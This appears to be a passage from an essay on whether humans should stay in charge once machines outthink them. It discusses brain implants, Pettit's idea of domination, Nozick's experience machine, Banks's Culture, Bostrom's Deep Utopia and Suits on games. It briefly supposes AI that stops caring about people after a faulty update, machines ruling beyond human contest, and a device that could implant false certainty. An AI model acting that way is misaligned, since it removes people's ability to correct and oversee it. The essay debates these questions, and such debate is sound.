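Amodei also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control for commercial and political reasons while selling much the same products as Anthropic. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. The accusation is plausible, but it applies to Anthropic too. Mills reports that some AI leaders fear that talk of handing over decisions will feed a public backlash, so every company has a reason to say that people will stay in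 charge, whether or not it believes this. The sacrifices a company makes are better evidence of its beliefs than these statements. Amodei says Anthropic risked its future by refusing to let its existing models be used for autonomous weapons. Giving outside evaluators the power to stop a profitable release would be similar evidence.

### Joining the machines

Some people think humans could keep up with machines by changing themselves. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that in the 2030s tiny robots in the brain would connect it to computers elsewhere, and that by 2045 people would have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold. Elon Musk has said for years that people will be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence. He founded Neuralink partly to give people a better chance of keeping up, by building a faster link between brains and computers.

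The devices that exist are medical. Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024. The implant's 1,024 electrodes pick up signals from the part of the brain that controls movement, which allowed a paralysed man to move a cursor by thinking about it. Two years later the company reported 21 participants in its trials. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $250 million from investors including OpenAI. It hopes to use molecules and ultrasound to reach the brain without placing electrodes in it, but at that time it was still doing research and had no product. Musk and Altman would each profit both from AI and from devices promoted as a way to help people keep up with it.

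A faster link would help most if the brain could produce much more information than the fingers can type. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people's behavior conveys only about 10 bits a second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English text contains roughly one bit per character, because a reader can usually guess what comes next, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

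They found similar rates in other activities. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion who solves the cube blindfolded first looks at it for about five and a half seconds, taking in about 12 bits a second. The senses take in roughly a billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of them before a person acts.

At 10 bits a second, someone awake for 16 hours gets through about 72 kilobytes a day, or roughly 2 gigabytes in eighty years. Zheng and Meister concluded that Musk could get his thoughts across just as well by telephone as through a brain implant. Neuralink's results roughly fit this. Its first patient reached about 8 bits a second with the cursor, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. The implant restored an ability he had lost but did not take him beyond what other people can do.

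The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that the estimate leaves out much of what the brain does, because controlling a body takes far more than 10 bits a second, although people are not aware of most of it. A link could perhaps use some of this capacity. But when someone decides whether to accept a machine's plan for a pension system, most of the time goes on deliberate thinking, which is what Zheng and Meister measured. If she spends ten seconds typing a question and five minutes considering the answer, even an instantaneous link would save her only about 3 per cent of her time.

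To keep up with a superintelligence, people would therefore need a device that did some of the thinking. Deutsch sees no obstacle to this in principle, but it would be hard to say how much of the result was the person's own. Suppose a woman with such a device becomes certain that she should reject the pension plan. She may have understood something that was previously beyond her, or the device may have reached the conclusion and made her feel certain of it. The two might feel the same to her, and she would have to rely on the device's maker to tell her which had happened.

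She might be able to find out by removing the device and trying to explain her reasons to someone who had never had one. If she could explain them, she would have learned something, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero. Otherwise, she would still need the device to do her thinking, and her influence would depend on whoever controlled it.

Timing is another problem for this plan. Doctors can justify brain surgery for a paralysed man, but a trial on healthy people would need much stronger evidence of safety. Nobody has yet shown that an implant makes a healthy person think better. Kurzweil expects his tiny robots in the 2030s, several years after some forecasters expect machines to do AI research better than any human.

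## Would being a well-treated spectator be bad?

Suppose people neither keep up with machines nor stay in charge of them, but everyone is healthy, rich and safe. People choose their own homes, friends, faiths and hobbies. Machines whose reasoning nobody can follow decide which laws to pass, what to build and whether to settle other planets, and they decide well. People may watch and comment, but nothing they say changes the decisions.

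What a well-treated spectator lacks is hard to identify, partly because influence usually brings several benefits at once. For example, a woman on the board that runs her town's water supply can stop the other members from cutting off her street. She also helps decide whether the town gets a new reservoir or lower bills, and she learns how the water reaches her tap. If a machine replaces the board, she loses some protection, some influence and probably some understanding. A trustworthy machine would make up for the lost protection, but not necessarily for the lost influence or understanding.

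### A kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination. One agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices more or less at will, even if it never does. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for defending or criticizing the government, but lets her say what she likes at election time. Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks only with the employer's permission. He traces the idea to the Romans, who held that a slave with an easy-going master was still a slave.

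Spectators would be free to choose their homes and faiths only because the machines let them. Pettit thinks free people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and that someone can lack this freedom without knowing it. So even spectators who never thought about the machines would lack it, because the machines could still overrule their choices.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies Pettit's standard to a superintelligence with limited powers to govern. To avoid domination, people must be able to contest its decisions, so they must be able to tell when a decision is arbitrary. Rost argues that even a perfectly benevolent machine would dominate people who could not do this. He doubts that better institutions would solve the problem if the gap in ability were permanent.

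*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines domination differently, as using power over someone for one's own ends without regard for theirs. A machine that really helped people live as they wanted would be doing the opposite. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose view Pettit discusses, is more concerned about one person standing beneath another in a hierarchy. He thinks this can happen only between human beings, so a machine could not make anyone inferior in his sense, though he accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable too. Some people might prefer a machine's rule because they would no longer have to defer to richer or better-connected neighbours.

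Whichever definition is right, spectators run a risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the machines stop caring about people, perhaps because of a faulty update. The chance of this happening is about 8 per cent over an 80-year life and about 63 per cent over a thousand years. People with influence might notice the fault and correct it, but spectators could do nothing.

### If the goodwill were guaranteed

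Even if the machines' goodwill were certain to last, it would matter what guaranteed it. If people could enforce it by replacing any machine that broke its promises, they would have authority and would not be spectators. If the only guarantee were the machines' own character, Pettit would presumably say that people still lived by the machines' permission.

But his complaint would then lose much of its force. A slave has reason to fear even a kind master, who may change his mind, die or sell the slave to someone worse. People would have no such reason to fear a machine that could never do any of these things. The remaining objection is closer to Estlund's, that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule, however kindly they would do it.

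Goodwill also leaves many choices open. A kind machine might have to decide whether to flood a valley to supply a city with clean power or keep the valley's old villages, and whether people should settle a thousand planets or leave them wild. Well-meaning people disagree about such questions, and more intelligence would not necessarily settle them. If the machine asked people and did what they said, people would be participants again. If it chose for itself, they could end up with a pleasant civilisation that none of them had chosen. Ball would add that they had neglected their duty to look after the civilisation they inherited.

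This seems the best reason to want influence for more than protection. It applies mainly to choices between good outcomes, since few people would insist on getting their own way if it meant that thousands died.

### The machine that gets your results for you

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that could give someone any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would not know she was in the tank. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because, besides pleasant feelings, they want to do things, be a certain sort of person, and be in contact with a reality that people did not make.

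Well-treated spectators live in the real world, unlike people in Nozick's experience machine. Their friends are real, and if one of them writes a novel, she has really written it. Their situation is closer to that of someone using the "result machine", a less famous device in the same passage, which produces in the world any result its user would have produced. The user gets the change she wanted without having to make it. Nozick found it disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them.

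A scientist might spend ten years looking for a treatment for the disease that killed her father, only for a machine to find one in an afternoon. She would be wrong to wish it hadn't, and she would probably be overjoyed, but she might also feel a loss. Her wish to do the work herself is reasonable, but it matters much less than the patients. The desire to do things oneself is therefore a weak reason to keep people in charge of the decisions with the highest stakes.

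It is also unclear how much people's reactions to imaginary machines prove. *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) compares Nozick's passage to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in it. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they were already in such a machine, many chose to stay. People may therefore be reluctant to plug in partly because they don't want to leave a familiar life, and people today may dislike the idea of a spectator's life for the same reason.

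### Side characters in the Culture

Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture describe a society of well-treated spectators. Its people are beautiful, live for about four hundred years and have glands that release pleasant drugs on command. Superintelligent Minds run their ships and cities. Banks wrote that the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within itself was "the urge not to feel useless", so it does good works among less advanced civilisations.

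In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that the trouble with the Culture is the Minds themselves, even if they never meddle. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who defeats the White Witch while the four human children are "just along for the ride". The Culture's good works cannot give people a purpose if any Mind could do them better and faster. Yudkowsky thinks humans "need to be needed", and that inventing little roles for them would not be enough. He would prefer people to grow gradually into Minds, with no superintelligence competing with them in the meantime.

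One reader answered that people in the Culture do need the Minds, because human societies keep producing people who try to seize power. That is a good reason to have a powerful guard, but a guard could stop tyrants and leave the other decisions to people.

Yudkowsky also says little about how people can need one another. Most people are main characters only to a few others. A girl whose grandfather is teaching her to fish does not want a better teacher, and neither of them loses anything when a machine sets energy policy. Machines that were better company than grandfathers would threaten people's importance to one another more than machines that set policy.

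### From agents to patients

Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, makes a related argument without assuming superintelligence. A moral agent can take responsibility for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can harm or benefit, and to which they owe duties. Adults are both, but Danaher expects machines to make people more like patients and less like agents. He does not think people would lose their capacity for agency altogether, but he compares it to a muscle that wastes away without exercise.

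Losing one outlet for agency would not matter much if people could turn to another, so he considers three:

- **Work.** People provide for others and develop virtues through their jobs. A basic income would replace their wages, but they would receive it without having produced anything of value.
- **Government.** People with more free time could take part in politics, but algorithms are taking over there too. An official who follows a program's advice without understanding or questioning it is little more than a "rubber stamp".
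- **Private life.** People could still pursue friendship, art and fitness, but they already let algorithms choose their dates and devices push them to exercise.

Chan replies in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity* that Danaher has to show that AI will be friendly and that people will rely on it too much in their personal lives. Well-treated spectators have friendly AI by definition, so only the second point matters here. Danaher does not measure this reliance. Some people send romantic messages that a chatbot wrote, but many others will probably keep writing their own. Someone who keeps her promises, brings up children and forgives her brother is exercising moral agency, even if she has no influence on history.

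The more worrying implication of Danaher's argument concerns rights. He points out that liberal states limit their interference with citizens because they regard them as agents. If people hardly acted as agents any more, whoever governed them would have less reason to respect their choices. Goodwill would not prevent this, since even kind parents often overrule their toddlers.

### People who never steered anything

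An obvious reply is that most people have always been spectators of history. A French peasant in 1300 had no say over wars or the Church, but could still have a good marriage, good friends and a sense of humour. Few people today have any noticeable influence beyond their family and workplace. If their lives are good, then a good life doesn't require influence over history.

A well-treated spectator's life would not be worthless, but people can live well and still lack something they ought to have. Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. Many of them lived happily, but excluding them was still unjust.

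The peasant was also less of a spectator than he seems. He had no influence on the kingdom, but if he and his neighbours had not brought in the harvest, their children would have gone hungry. A spectator in a world of capable machines would be far richer and safer than he was, but might never do anything that others depended on.

### What is left when effort is unnecessary

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what could give life meaning in a "post-instrumental" world, where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In the shallow kind, people have no jobs, and Bostrom thinks a culture that taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation would mostly solve the problem. In the deep kind, even effort for one's own benefit is unnecessary. Tiny robots could keep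 people fit while they slept, and machines could put knowledge of French directly into their brains.

Bostrom is fairly optimistic even about deep redundancy. He expects enhanced minds to experience more beauty and pleasure than people can now, and machines to design absorbing challenges for them, which he calls "artificial purpose". The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom* describes quieter values, such as honouring ancestors and keeping up traditions, that urgent problems now overshadow. These would be hard to hand over completely, since a machine could put flowers on a grave for a daughter but could not remember her parent for her.

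Hammerton also describes Bostrom's disagreement with the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who thinks a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. Bostrom accepts that people in his utopia would fail this test, but asks why loving and appreciating the good things around them would not be enough. If Bostrom is right, a spectator could have a very meaningful life.

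This is plausible for some goods. Someone who listens closely to music all her life may get as much from it as a mediocre violinist does. It is less plausible for justice or courage, because a person who admires courage but never faces danger has little chance to be brave. Hammerton mainly complains that Bostrom does not say how to weigh lost meaning against extra beauty and pleasure, so readers cannot tell whether the exchange would be worth it.

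### Games worth playing

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave a bolder answer in *The Grasshopper* (1978), which retells Aesop's fable with the idle grasshopper as its hero. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026). In golf, for example, the aim is to get a ball into a hole. The rules forbid carrying it there, the easiest method, and players accept the rules because there would be no golf without them.

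The definition explains why machines do not spoil games. A helicopter landed on the summit of Everest in 2005, and people still climb the mountain because they want to climb it, not just be at the top. Chess has likewise become more popular since Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Suits argued that if people had everything they could want, games would be the only thing left worth doing. Someone could still build a house if houses were free, but building it would be a game.

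Danaher built on Suits in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). Games partly resolve Danaher's earlier worry, since players need skill and perseverance and have to take responsibility for their moves. But Yudkowsky complained that even the Culture's most complicated games have no lasting consequences for the players' lives. Suits also expressed a doubt through his Grasshopper, who fears that most people would not find life worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful.

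Suppose a mathematician has spent years on a problem and a machine then solves it. He could keep working on it, though in Suits's terms he would be playing a game with a rule against looking up the answer. He might enjoy the game, but it is not what he set out to do. Games are a poor substitute for work whose value lay in its result, even if they are a good one for work that people would do for its own sake.

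### Learning what the machines know

An essay in Nautilus argues that scientists would have plenty to do even if machines solved every problem. If an alien landed on Earth already knowing everything scientists hope to discover, people would first have to learn to talk to it, and might then spend generations learning what it knew. The essay also points out that early Western scientists pursued their work even though they believed God already had all the answers.

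The essay also compares science to watchmaking. Seiko's first quartz watch, introduced in 1969, kept time far better than any mechanical watch. The Swiss industry eventually flourished again by making ever more intricate mechanical watches, which people value for their craft. That recovery is only mildly reassuring, since the quartz watch devastated the industry first. Scientists also need salaries, and a government that funds cancer research to get cures might not pay people to learn how a machine found them.

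In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick argued that a connection with reality is valuable in itself, not just as a way to become happier. People want to know why a star exploded a million years ago, even though they can do nothing about it. Students still enjoy seeing why the square root of two cannot be a fraction, though the Greeks worked it out over two thousand years ago. So understanding can be worth having even if it gives us no influence and others had it first.

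Spectators would therefore lose less here than elsewhere, provided the machines explained themselves and people could understand the explanations. If Deutsch is right, people could keep studying for as long as they liked, though McGinn's view implies that some of the most interesting explanations would be beyond them. They would then have only rough translations, like the human scientists in Chiang's story.

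But people want to understand a decision that affects them for a different reason than they want to understand astronomy. If a machine decides to flood a man's town, he wants to know why so that he can object. If he cannot change the decision, even a perfect explanation gives him only part of what he wanted.

### Would anyone miss it?

Yudkowsky mentions giving human-level minds a different emotional makeup as another way for them to live alongside superintelligences. The same change could happen without anyone redesigning people. Children who grew up with wise machines might find wanting a say in history as odd as most people today would find wanting a say in the tides.

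If only feelings matter, being a spectator isn't bad for people who are content with it. On Pettit's view, contentment isn't enough, because people can lack freedom without noticing. Anyone disturbed by Moravec's robots, built to enjoy their bondage, should also be uneasy about people who learn to enjoy having no influence. Still, someone who has never wanted to play the violin is not worse off for being unable to play it, and future people might feel the same way about governing. One way to find out would be to offer them some of the decisions back, but the machines would have to agree.
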